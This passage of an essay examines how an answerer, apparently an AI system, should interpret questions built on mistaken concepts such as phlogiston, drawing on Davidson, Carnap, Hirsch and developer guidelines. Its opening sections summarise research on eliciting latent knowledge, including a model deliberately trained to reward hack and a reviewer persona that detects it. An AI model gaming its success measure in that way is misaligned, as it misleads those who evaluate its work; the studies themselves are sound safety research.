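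Finding it without labels proved harder. A leading method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature of a network's activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its denial, as truth does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also from 2023, proved that arbitrary features can pass this test. For example, "Bob would agree with this" passes if Bob has an opinion on the statement. This is a practical counterpart to the permutation proof, since consistency among sentences isn't enough to establish what they are about.

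*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) helped clarify when methods that don't use human labels can work. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. Such a method can bring out an idea of poetic quality that the model already has, but not a private rule that someone else made up. The paper also shows why developers want to avoid human labels. On a task at which models far outperform people, five annotators were right on only 60 per cent of 100 test examples, and prompting a model with their labels failed to bring out its full ability.

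The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Inside-Out* (2025) explains that a probe trained to tell correct answers from invented ones may simply learn which answers the model rates as likely, because the model usually rates invented answers as unlikely. The paper instead used mistakes that the model itself had produced, on questions whose answers it mostly knew. The training data then included false answers that the model rated as likely, which helps separate truth from likelihood. The vault's training data did not separate the diamond's presence from its appearance in the picture in this way.

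*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest stress test. It compares methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy labelled cases, such as which of two numbers is larger, and are then tested on harder ones. The models were the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

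In one experiment, methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers chose a solution at random and added a remark that some character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The opinion had a larger effect than superficial changes did: for most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. Following somebody's opinion instead of the truth is a small-scale version of the human simulator. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning. The exception combined many probes, and it didn't do reliably well on other tasks.

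They also tested whether methods could detect malicious computer commands when 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. The score is the chance that a method ranks a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. Only the probe trained on easy labelled cases exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. So learning from cases that people can check sometimes carries over to cases they can't, but a developer with only the easy cases couldn't tell which model to trust.

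Other results are more encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to switch to an alternate personality that honestly reviews the model's own response. The researchers applied this to a model deliberately given a tendency to reward hack, which means to game the measure of success instead of doing the task. The reviewer detected the hacking with 96.0 per cent accuracy, although its training contained no examples of it. It also did much better than linear probes on topics left out of training. This is good evidence that honest reporting can generalise to a new kind of misconduct. But people have a word for reward hacking and can recognise it when someone points it out, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reviewer could report something that people have no concept of.

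*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on judgements labelled by the quality of the evaluator, then asking it to answer as a hypothetical ideal evaluator would. This is close to Jackman's idea of asking what a speaker would say if she knew everything the interpreter knows. The method would solve the vault problem if the model learned that better evaluators get closer to the truth about the diamond. If the model learned only that better evaluators watch more cameras, it would answer as someone watching a great many cameras would, and that person could still be wrong about the diamond.

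The last of Canavan and colleagues' tests bears most directly on phlogiston. They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer and so should get scores in the middle. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, scoring over 0.8 on the same kind of scale, but every method was about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematical ones. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A system trained in this way would probably give a figure if asked how much phlogiston charcoal contains.

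## Telling a reading of the question from a replacement for it

Suppose such a system tells the chemist that charcoal is about 90 per cent phlogiston. The system has taken "phlogiston" to refer to carbon, and the figure is reasonable for the carbon in good charcoal. But the chemist had asked about an ingredient that he thinks charcoal shares with iron and sulphur. Although the reply is true on the system's reading, it has made his mistake worse, because he now believes that charcoal is nearly pure phlogiston and that a bar of iron contains some of the same stuff.

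A critic could say that the principle of charity encourages answerers to replace the question. Under the principle, an answerer prefers readings on which the asker is right, and an answerer free to choose what a question is about can turn almost any mistaken question into a sound one. Since nobody asked the sound question, it is a replacement for the original rather than a reading of it. Replacements can be useful, and askers sometimes welcome them, but it is a problem when the answerer presents one as what the asker meant.

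### Changing a belief or changing a meaning

Davidson seems to leave the answerer free to do this, since he held that nothing can force an interpreter to attribute a difference to someone's beliefs rather than to his concepts. Priestley accepted the sentence "A burning metal gives off phlogiston", and Lavoisier rejected it. An interpreter can report that the two men disagreed about metals, or that Priestley was saying something Lavoisier would have accepted in other words. Both reports fit the evidence if she knows only which sentences each man held true.

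The same choice arises when one person changes his mind. When Kirwan gave up phlogiston, he may have stopped believing something, as it seems natural to say, or his words may have changed their meaning. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend, whom Davidson quotes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that a theory's principles help give its terms their meanings, so scientists who drop the principles drop the old meanings too. If so, the sentence Kirwan rejected in 1791 no longer meant what it had when he accepted it, and he never contradicted his earlier self. Davidson thought this showed only the familiar fact that the truth of a sentence depends on the language it belongs to. The historian Thomas Kuhn had described scientists with rival theories as living in different worlds, but Davidson suggested that they may be "only words apart".

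People can use the same word with different meanings without noticing. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, imagines a textbook that says China has over one billion people. The sentence is true in American English, where "one billion" means a thousand million, but false in the older British usage, where it means a million million.

The opposite can also happen, as Davidson shows by imagining himself as Minister of Scientific Language. The Minister wants people to stop using words for emotions, thoughts and intentions, and to talk instead about the physiological states he takes to be more or less the same things. Suppose a citizen obeys, and mentions a state of his nerves whenever he would once have said he was afraid. The Minister can't tell from this whether the citizen has adopted a new concept, because the citizen may be using the new phrase exactly as he used to use "afraid".

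An answerer that wrote "electrons" wherever the chemist wrote "phlogiston" would be in the Minister's position. The chemist might learn to say that burning metals lose electrons, but add that the calx left behind has hardly any. He would be using "electrons" to mean phlogiston. The answerer could discover this by asking him about calxes, but not by checking that he said "electrons". An answerer could also change the question while keeping its wording, for example by keeping the word "phlogiston" but giving figures for carbon.

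### Strawson's objection to Carnap

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing concepts openly. In what he called *explication*, a theorist replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be simple, useful for stating laws, and similar enough to the old one to be used instead in most cases. Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", which we judge by touch, with temperature. Pinder (2018) gives a more recent example in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. When astronomers found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they could not say whether it was a tenth planet, so they defined a new concept of planet that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

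P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this method can't solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts, and that using it on them is "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be wrong, yet a plate can't be both warm and cold, which suggests that it is really neither. Talking only about temperature removes the puzzle, because a thermometer reading need not match what anyone feels, and at least one of Jessica and Luke is mistaken. But this doesn't explain why neither seemed mistaken. People use "warm" both for a quality of the plate and for how it feels, and the puzzle comes from the way these uses interact. "Temperature" has a narrower purpose, so it never raises the puzzle and can't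 explain it.

Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, while science needs special tools such as the microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept, however, wants to understand that concept.

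Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, discuss another of Carnap's replies, that people often only think they know how to use their everyday concepts. He gave Zeno's paradoxes about motion as evidence that ordinary usage can lead to contradictions. Schroeder and Preston answer that a philosopher produced those paradoxes by misinterpreting words that cause no trouble in ordinary use. Carnap's reply is stronger for "phlogiston", because the trouble came from chemists' ordinary use of the word. Chemists were right to replace it, but it doesn't follow that an answerer may replace it in someone else's question.

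Whether replacing a question does any harm depends on what the asker wants. The astronomers who redefined "planet" wanted to classify bodies in the solar system, and had no interest in what puzzled people about the everyday idea. Likewise, if a man with a furnace and a heap of calx asks about phlogiston because he wants metal, an answer about carbon will help him get it. But if he wants to know whether Lavoisier is right that phlogiston doesn't exist, an answer about carbon doesn't address his question.

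Pinder also distinguishes full explication, which drops the old concept, from partial explication, which uses the old and new concepts side by side. The objection that explication changes the subject applies only to the full kind. An answerer that talks about carbon and explains how it differs from what the chemist calls phlogiston has not replaced his question.

Schroeder and Preston doubt that even this helps. They argue that if the new concept differs a lot from the old one, an answer about the new one doesn't settle the original question. This objection applies fully to carbon and phlogiston. They also argue that if the two concepts hardly differ, we could have answered the original question directly. That is a problem for a philosopher who has mastered both concepts, but it matters less to an answerer whose knowledge of dephlogisticated air consists of facts about oxygen, because it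 needs the near equivalent, oxygen, to find those facts.

### Disputes in which everybody is right

Carnap's theorist at least announces the replacement. Eli Hirsch uses charity to argue that the two sides in some disputes have only ever disagreed about words. An answerer that followed his method carelessly could reinterpret a question without noticing.

The disputes are about which physical objects exist. In a typical one from *Ontological Realism* (Sider, 2009), one philosopher says that tables exist and another says there are only tiny particles arranged in the shape of tables. They agree about what something would have to be like to count as a table, so their dispute isn't about the meaning of "table". They would disagree even about a world that contained just two particles, because one thinks the particles would make up a third thing. If they are talking past each other, the ambiguity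 must be in the words "there exist".

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, thinks that many disputes about the ontology of physical objects are verbal. He begins with an acquaintance who insists that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked as she does, its members would look straight at a glass and say "Here is a cup". It would be uncharitable to suppose that they were all wrong about what was in front of them, so in their language "cup" covers glasses. Hirsch calls a dispute verbal if each side's claims come out true when charitably interpreted as the language of a whole community.

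He then considers a room with a brown pencil on the table and a pink ball on the floor. Some philosophers would say, "Something here is first brown and later pink," because they believe in an object made up of an early stage of the pencil and a later stage of the ball. Others deny that such an object exists. Both sides accept "First there is something brown in the room, and later there is something pink." The second group can therefore take the first group's sentence to mean only this, and the first group can suppose that the second uses "something" for a narrower range of objects. On these readings, each side speaks truly in its own language.

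An answerer could try the same thing with phlogiston, by giving truth conditions for whole phrases instead of looking for a referent:

- "*x* loses phlogiston" is true if *x* takes up oxygen.
- "*x* gains phlogiston" is true if *x* gives up oxygen.
- "*x* contains phlogiston" is true if *x* can take up oxygen.

This reading is more charitable than any of the candidate referents. It makes at least four of Priestley's six commitments true, while taking phlogiston to be electrons makes only three true. A burning metal takes up oxygen, a calx becomes metal when it gives oxygen up, and metals, charcoal and sulphur can all take oxygen up. The air that Priestley said gains phlogiston until a flame goes out gives up its oxygen. On this reading, the answer to question 2 is yes, and Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about burning all along.

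Hirsch's own account gives two reasons to reject it. The people who accept the strange sentence about the pencil and ball will say, if asked, that it is equivalent to the plain one, and Hirsch thinks we should believe them. Priestley would not have said that losing phlogiston was the same as taking up oxygen. He thought a burning metal both took something in and gave something off.

The other reason is what Hirsch calls "charity to retraction". Suppose a man claims that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. Experiments would soon make him take this back. Interpreting him as speaking a language in which his claim was true would make him wrong to retract it, and that isn't charitable. The same goes for someone who says that eighteen rows of seven coins make 146, and then counts them. An interpreter has to consider what people would say after learning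 more, as well as what they have already said. For this reason Hirsch thinks that most disputes outside philosophy are real disagreements. If Kirwan's defence of phlogiston in 1787 was true because it was about oxygen, he was wrong to give it up in 1791.

*Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* argues that the principle of charity that supports Hirsch's position also defeats it. Whether or not this objection succeeds against Hirsch, a similar one applies to the reading in terms of oxygen. Priestley and Lavoisier both believed that they disagreed with each other, and an interpreter who reads both of them as right about metals has to treat that belief as false.

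### When something else outweighs charity

In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, Sider (2014) replies to Hirsch that, as Lewis also thought, the naturalness of a referent can outweigh the charitable aim of making what people say true. He adds that even if charity governs ordinary English, philosophers could agree to use "there exist" for whatever meaning best matches the structure of the world, and hold their debate in that language, which he calls Ontologese. This proposal assumes that the world's structure favors one meaning of "there exist", which Hirsch denies.

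Hirsch objects that nobody can speak Sumerian just by announcing the intention to, and that a religious community cannot stipulate that interpreters must be more charitable to its religious statements than to its other remarks. Sider replies that speakers can suspend charity in limited ways. Scientists debating whether simultaneity is transitive might learn that, in ordinary usage, it is transitive by definition. They would agree to set that definition aside, because they want to know about the structure of time. His reply seems right, at least when speakers ask for less charity, since they are only accepting a greater risk of being wrong. A chemist who believes in phlogiston could ask for less charity by saying, "Never mind how we use the word. Does any such substance exist?" An answerer that then reinterpreted "phlogiston" to make his belief true would be ignoring his request.

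Sider thinks that theoretical terms such as "charge" already work like this. Speakers use them to pick out some real kind, so charity has less influence on what they refer to than it has for "sofa" or "game". "Phlogiston" was such a term, and the chemists who used it took the risk that it named nothing. But Sider also says that a theoretical term refers to whatever natural kind is in the vicinity, and an answerer might decide that electrons are close enough. The answerer could then use its own physics to replace the chemist's question, even if its use of charity were limited.

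### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

The best reply to the charge of rewriting comes from the same lecture that seemed to license it. Davidson's main target there was the idea that people may have conceptual schemes so different that neither can express what the other thinks. If this were true of the chemist and the answerer, a silent replacement might be the best anyone could do. Davidson first argues that nobody can make sense of a complete failure of translation:

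1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages.
2. A completely different scheme would therefore belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To recognise it as a language, we would need some mark of a language other than our being able to translate it. The usual suggestions are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
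4. Someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. A language that organised the world would likewise have to sort the things in it, and we could translate its words for the things that our language sorts too.
5. A theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable".
6. We have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. To say what makes "La nieve es blanca" true in Spanish, we say that snow is white, which translates it.
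7. So we can't make sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.

Davidson also rejects an attempt to reach an untranslatable language in stages. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we might wonder whether we had translated *them* correctly. The same doubt would arise about an AI system that claimed to be translating from concepts no person could share.

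The third step is the weakest, because a language might relate to the world in some way besides organising or fitting it. Goldberg makes this objection, but adds that Davidson doesn't need the argument about complete failure if his argument about partial failure works.

When translation partially fails, we can translate some of a speaker's sentences but not others. We have to assume general agreement before we can translate anything, so we can identify a sentence we can't translate only because we have understood the sentences around it. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were *radically* different from ours. For the same reason, he sees no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. We describe either kind of difference using what we share, and the more we share, the more clearly we can describe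 it.

The chemist and the answerer can both talk about metals, calxes, charcoal, air, weight and smell. The answerer can therefore tell the chemist, in words he already has, that a burning metal takes something from the air, which makes the metal heavier, and gives up no ingredient in return. It can add that charcoal turns the calx back into metal by taking that something away. The answerer can say all this without mentioning oxygen, electrons or phlogiston. As Davidson points out, Kuhn did much the same when he explained older science to modern readers in modern language.

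If the argument works, it removes the excuse that the answerer had no other way to reply, but it doesn't forbid replacing the question without saying so. Goldberg suggests that the argument also shows that everyone has the same conceptual scheme, which Davidson denied. Davidson thought it made no sense to speak of one scheme if there could not be two. Goldberg answers that we can contrast all languages with noises that aren't language. An answerer needn't settle this, because it can find common ground with the asker on either view.

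### Wang's objection

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson’s Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that people with rival theories often disagree about which sentences are true *or false* at all, whereas Davidson supposes that they disagree about which sentences are true. A practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine might say that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western doctor would not call this false, because she has no idea how to justify it and so the question of whether it is true never comes up for her. Wang thinks the same thing happened between Priestley and Lavoisier.

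If Wang is right, an interpreter can't match the central sentences of one theory with sentences of the other, so the principle of charity can't be applied. But Priestley and Lavoisier are a poor example, because each seems to have understood what the other was claiming. Lavoisier understood the claim that metals lose an ingredient well enough to argue that it was false, and Priestley understood Lavoisier's explanation of the minium experiment well enough to test it. Kirwan understood both theories and moved from one to the other.

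Wang's description does suit the charcoal question. A modern chemist can't supply a figure, and "none" sounds like a measurement of something that exists. But the answerer can use words that both sides share to explain why there is no figure. The question falsely assumes that charcoal, iron and sulphur burn by giving off a common ingredient.

Wang also accepts that people share an everyday experience of flowers, rivers and other people, and a set of basic concepts for objects that persist in space and time. This is most of what an answerer needs. In his view, more advanced conceptual schemes interpret this common experience in different ways. Mice, jars and flames belong to the shared part. His remaining objection is that some theoretical words may have too few connections to it. The Western doctor could tell a patient what a scan of her spleen showed and which treatments relieve the pain,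 but still be unable to say whether she had an excess of yin. An answerer in that position should admit that it can't answer the question as the patient put it, and shouldn't present the scan results as an answer about yin.

### Four checks

These disputes suggest four checks for an answerer that has chosen a reading and wants to know whether it has replaced the question:

1. Can the asker still be wrong on this reading?
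2. Does the reading fit the word in the asker's other sentences?
3. If the asker learned the facts, would he say "That is what I meant" or "Then I was mistaken"?
4. Does the answer serve the purpose for which he asked?

Davidson says that his method is meant to make disagreement meaningful, not to eliminate it, so a reading that guarantees the asker is right should make us suspicious. Reading question 2 in terms of oxygen does this. Metals burn in air by taking up oxygen, so the question becomes whether a burning metal burns. We also have to check whether the asker could be wrong about what the question takes for granted. If "phlogiston" refers to carbon, the chemist can be wrong about how much of it charcoal contains, but not about whether it exists. A reading that makes everything he says false easily passes this first check, though, so passing it doesn't prove that a reading is good.

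The Minister needed the second check. The answerer puts the proposed meaning into the asker's other sentences and sees whether the asker would have had any reason to say the results. Reading Priestley's "phlogiston" as carbon fails at once, because he would then have held that sulphur contains carbon and that inflammable air is carbon, alone or combined with water. The reading in terms of oxygen does better, but only by giving "contains" and "loses" special meanings, and Priestley used both words in the ordinary way. He thought one might drive phlogiston out of a metal and catch it in a vessel, and in 1783 he believed he had a sample of it.

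The third check combines Hirsch's charity to retraction with Jackman's idea of entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how readily a speaker would give them up. The answerer should imagine telling the asker the facts in words they share, because a sentence like "Phlogiston turns out to be electrons" already assumes that his word referred to electrons. It should also ignore retractions that come only from learning how other people use a word. Hirsch's acquaintance, for example, would stop calling glasses "cups" if she found that nobody else did, but she would have learned nothing new about glasses.

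For the fourth check, suppose the man with the furnace wants to make lead from minium, and asks how much phlogiston his charcoal contains so that he knows how much charcoal to use. A gram of carbon can in principle turn about 29 grams of minium into lead, if all the carbon becomes carbon dioxide. This figure is far more useful to him than being told, correctly, that phlogiston doesn't exist.

The table applies the checks to the main readings. "A supposed ingredient" means the substance that phlogiston theorists believed in, which doesn't exist.

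| Question and reading | Can he still be wrong? | Does it fit his other sentences? | What would he say? | Does it serve his purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse question: oxygen | Yes, since the mouse might have died sooner | Yes, apart from his explanation of the name | "That is the gas I meant" | Yes |
| Burning metal: taking up oxygen | No | Only if "contains" and "loses" change their meanings | "Then I was mistaken", if he is like Kirwan | Not if he wants to know which theory is right |
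| Burning metal: electrons | Yes, about calxes, but hardly about this question | No, because a calx is full of electrons | Uncertain, since nobody could offer Kirwan electrons | No |
| Burning metal: a supposed ingredient | Yes | Yes | "Then I was mistaken", if he is like Kirwan | Yes, if he wants to know which theory is right |
| Charcoal: carbon | Only about the amount | No | "Then charcoal has no phlogiston" | Yes, if he wants metal |
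| Charcoal: a supposed ingredient | Yes | Yes | "Then charcoal has no phlogiston" | Only if he also learns what charcoal does |

Oxygen passes all four checks in the mouse question, with one reservation about the name. For the other two questions, the best reading is that the chemist asked about an ingredient that doesn't exist. This gives the answerer a reason to conclude that "phlogiston" has no referent, and that reason doesn't depend on the weights in a score or on where the answerer sets a threshold.

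### When the checks conflict

The third and fourth checks give different results for charcoal. The man with the furnace needs the figure for carbon, but he would not say that he had meant carbon by "phlogiston". The answerer should use the third check to decide what the question means and the fourth to decide what else to tell him. A figure that passes only the fourth check is worth offering, provided the answerer presents it as a replacement.

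The second and third checks give different answers for "dephlogisticated air". In the laboratory, the phrase fits oxygen very well. But chemists also spoke of "phlogisticated air", and giving "phlogisticated" and "dephlogisticated" matching meanings leads back to a theory on which both phrases describe the amount of phlogiston in a gas. The mouse question is about how long an animal lives in a particular gas. If the asker would keep the gas and give up the theory, his own priorities settle the matter in favour of oxygen. If he had asked why dephlogisticated air contains so little phlogiston, they would probably settle it in favour of the phlogiston reading.

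Sometimes the third check gives no result. The Newtonian physicist who learns about relativity might say that he had meant rest mass, or that he had been wrong to think there was only one kind of mass, and he might have no reason to prefer either answer. Priestley heard most of Lavoisier's evidence and kept his theory, so we don't know what would have made him retract. An answerer that can't ask has to rely on the first two checks, which can rule out a bad reading but often leave several possible.

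Only the middle two checks rest on charity. The second is close to Wilson's rule, which gives a name one referent throughout a speaker's statements, but this check tests whether he had reason to make those statements as well as whether they are true. The third uses a more demanding kind of charity that also respects what the speaker would say after learning more. It leaves far less room for rewriting the question than counting true beliefs does, because the asker's own retractions count against a reading that makes him right too easily.

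The first check limits charity. Someone who sincerely asks a question accepts that the answer depends on the facts, so he has to be able to get an answer he doesn't like. The fourth check rests on cooperation rather than understanding. An answerer that said only "none" to the man with the furnace would have understood his question, but the man still wouldn't know how much charcoal to use.

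## Wording the answer once a reading is chosen

Suppose the answerer has decided that the charcoal question is about an ingredient that doesn't exist. It could reply "none", explain why there is no figure, offer the figure for carbon as a substitute, or ask what the chemist wants the figure for. All four replies fit this reading, but each would leave the chemist with different beliefs.

### Five kinds of reply

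| Reply | When it is appropriate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | Every plausible reading gives the same answer, or only one reading passes the four checks and the asker would recognise it | If the answerer has misread the question, the asker can't tell |
| Answer and state the reading | One reading is clearly best, but the asker could have meant something else | An extra clause or sentence |
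| Give one answer per candidate referent | A few candidates fit about equally well and give different answers | A longer reply, and the asker may not know which answer he needs |
| Say that the term picks out nothing, and report what is true instead | On the best reading, the question assumes something that doesn't exist | The answerer has to explain itself in words the asker already has |
| Ask what the asker meant | The readings call for different actions, a mistake would be expensive, and the asker can tell the readings apart | A delay, and sometimes the answerer learns nothing |

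The condition in the last row, that the asker can tell the readings apart, matters most when the answerer draws distinctions the asker doesn't. If a system asked the Newtonian physicist whether he meant rest mass or relativistic mass, he couldn't say, because he has never distinguished them. Explaining the difference would take most of the words needed to answer him. A phlogiston chemist likewise can't say whether "phlogiston" means electrons or chemical energy. He can say what he is trying to do, though, so asking about his purpose is often more useful than asking what he means.

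Sometimes the person asking can also choose between candidate readings. Suppose the man with the furnace tells an AI agent, "Order me enough phlogiston to turn this minium into lead." Charcoal would work, and so would inflammable air, an explosive gas that Priestley took to be phlogiston in 1783. The man knows the words for both, so the agent should ask which he wants before it buys anything.

### Replies to the four questions

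The asker of the first three questions is again a chemist who follows Priestley. To the question whether a mouse can live longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air, a system could reply:

> Yes. Priestley shut a mouse in the air he got by heating a calx of mercury, and the mouse lasted half an hour, about twice as long as he expected in the same amount of common air. Chemists now call the gas from the calx oxygen.

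This reply describes how Priestley made the gas, so the chemist can tell which gas it means without a separate note on how the question was read. It avoids the name "dephlogisticated air" because repeating it would suggest that the theory behind the name is right. It also doesn't argue against the theory, because the chemist asked only about the mouse.

For the question whether a metal loses phlogiston when it burns:

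> No, because phlogiston doesn't exist. A burning metal takes something from the air, which is why the calx weighs more than the metal did, and it loses no ingredient. The inflammable air that Priestley got from hot iron came from moisture.

The first sentence stops the chemist from concluding that the metal keeps its phlogiston. The second is unlikely to persuade him by itself, since Priestley already knew about the gain in weight. The third therefore addresses the evidence he relied on. The reply leaves out electrons, because a chemist told that the metal loses them would probably take this as a "yes".

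For the question how much phlogiston charcoal contains:

> There is no figure, because charcoal, iron and sulphur don't share an ingredient of the kind you call phlogiston. Charcoal turns a calx back into metal by removing what the metal took from the air when it burned. In principle, one part of pure charcoal by weight can turn about 29 parts of minium back into lead.

The first sentence avoids a bare "none", which might lead the chemist to ask about iron next. The last sentence answers a different question, and its opening "if" makes that clear. For the man with the furnace, it would be better to put the last sentence first.

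The physicist's question was whether an electron's mass depends on its speed:

> That depends on which of two quantities you mean, and nobody could have told them apart at the speeds Newton studied. The electron's rest mass, which most physicists now call its mass, is the same at every speed. The quantity you multiply by velocity to get momentum grows with speed, and at 0.8 of the speed of light it is about 67 per cent larger than the rest mass.

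Under Field's rule neither "yes" nor "no" is true here, so the reply gives an answer for each candidate. It identifies the second quantity through the momentum calculations the physicist already does, because the label "relativistic mass" alone would have meant nothing to him.

### Stating a reading, asking, or saying nothing

Nobody wants an answerer that explains its interpretation of "mouse". A simple calculation shows roughly when a note about the reading is worth including. Let *p* be the probability that the answerer has chosen the reading the asker intended. Let *L* be the cost to the asker of relying on an answer to the wrong question, *a* the cost of one more exchange of messages, and *n* the cost of reading a note. If the asker always notices a wrong reading when the answerer states it, and then writes back, the expected costs are:

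- Answering without a note: (1 − *p*)*L*
- Answering with a note: *n* + (1 − *p*)*a*
- Asking first: *a*

Suppose a note takes 0.2 minutes to read, another exchange takes 2 minutes, and acting on the wrong answer wastes an hour (these figures are invented).

| Probability that the reading is right | No note | Note | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.9 | 6 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 2 minutes |
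| 0.999 | 0.06 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 2 minutes |

A note is less burdensome than asking first when *n* is less than *p* × *a*, which here means when the reading has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. Answering without a note is the least burdensome option only when the answerer is nearly certain of the reading, as it should be about "mouse".

But the answerer has to estimate *p*. If it estimates that its reading is 99.9 per cent likely to be right when the true figure is 90 per cent, it will leave out the note, and the expected loss will be 6 minutes instead of 0.4. The asker can't correct the estimate, because he sees only a fluent answer.

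A note is also less useful if the system acts before the asker can object, as the agent ordering gas might. In that case, asking first is better. And a note helps only if the asker can tell from it that the reading is wrong. A chemist who had not learned the new nomenclature would make little of "Taking phlogiston to be carbon", but he could object at once to "Taking phlogiston to be the part of charcoal that burns away, which iron and sulphur don't contain".

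### What an unstated reading does to the conversation

The calculation treats a misreading as one mistake that does a fixed amount of harm, but later messages can build on it. In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick explain how, using the idea of common ground, which is the information that people in a conversation presume they share. On the account they take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, and people interpret each new remark in light of what is already there.

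In their example, John believes Jones murdered Smith, while Mary believes Brown did. As they talk about "the murderer of Smith", John changes his beliefs about Jones and Mary changes hers about Brown. Neither notices the mismatch until they settle who did it. A chemist and an answerer that silently reads "phlogiston" as carbon are in the same position. If the answerer reports that heating wood without air leaves a material richer in phlogiston, the chemist will add this to his beliefs about the substance he thinks makes metals shine.

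A question can also add to the common ground. David Lewis compared conversation to a game with a scoreboard. When someone makes a move that the score doesn't yet allow, the other players can adjust the score to allow it, which Lewis called accommodation. "How much phlogiston does charcoal contain?" presupposes that charcoal contains some. If an answerer supplies a percentage, it accommodates the question, and both sides then appear to accept that phlogiston exists, though neither has asserted it. Accommodation is usually helpful because it saves people from spelling everything out, but here the answerer has to say openly that phlogiston doesn't exist.

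Sterken and Kirkpatrick propose eleven criteria, which they call CONTEXT-ALIGN, for a system that converses well. Several concern the choice among replies. The system should point out misunderstandings and ask users to resolve ambiguities, and users should be able to ask how it understands the context, for example, "What do you think my goal is here?" It could also confirm an assumption before proceeding or point out conflicting instructions. Their example of a conflict is a user who asks for a formal apology email to a boss but wants it to stay casual because the two are close friends.

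This gives the asker a remedy when the answerer has left out a note. The chemist could ask, "What did you take phlogiston to be?" But he would first have to suspect a misreading, and a reply that sounds like a normal answer gives him little reason to suspect one. The right to ask is therefore a poor replacement for a note when the asker wouldn't think of the substitution.

Another of Sterken and Kirkpatrick's criteria is that honesty and other ethical principles shouldn't disproportionately impair communication. This supports leaving an attack on phlogiston theory out of the reply about the mouse. Their own example goes further. A doctor withholds a terminal diagnosis out of compassion, saying less than the patient would normally expect, and they present this as a successful balance of norms. Even if they are right about the doctor, the example wouldn't justify sparing the chemist's feelings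 about phlogiston, because he asked in order to find out whether the theory was right.

They also argue that language models have a more basic limitation. People build up shared context gradually, but a user has to describe it to a model in a prompt, and the model then interprets later messages within that initial frame. They are inclined to think such limitations can't be overcome in principle, though they allow that they may be wrong. Some of their examples are too weak to support this conclusion. For instance, they write that a user can't persuade a model to adopt a sarcastic tone without a jailbreak, a trick for getting round its safety training. Yet under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the default against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). A more serious question,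 which researchers have tested, is whether models can abandon an early misreading.

### What developers ask of their systems

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to avoid reading people too literally or too freely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. By this standard, answering the man with the furnace with only "none" is too literal, and giving him a figure for carbon as if it were phlogiston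 is too liberal.

The constitution also lets Claude answer within a framework when the context makes clear that it is doing so. Explaining what a religious teaching means to believers, for example, doesn't endorse it. If a novelist checking a line of dialogue asks whether a burning metal loses its phlogiston, a system could therefore say yes. The same answer would mislead a pupil who thinks phlogiston is real. When the system can't tell which of them is asking, it can write "According to phlogiston theory, yes, but the theory is wrong," which serves both and takes less time than a clarifying question.

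OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models that take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. OpenAI warns in the new text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people most need it, and that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to more time for thought, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

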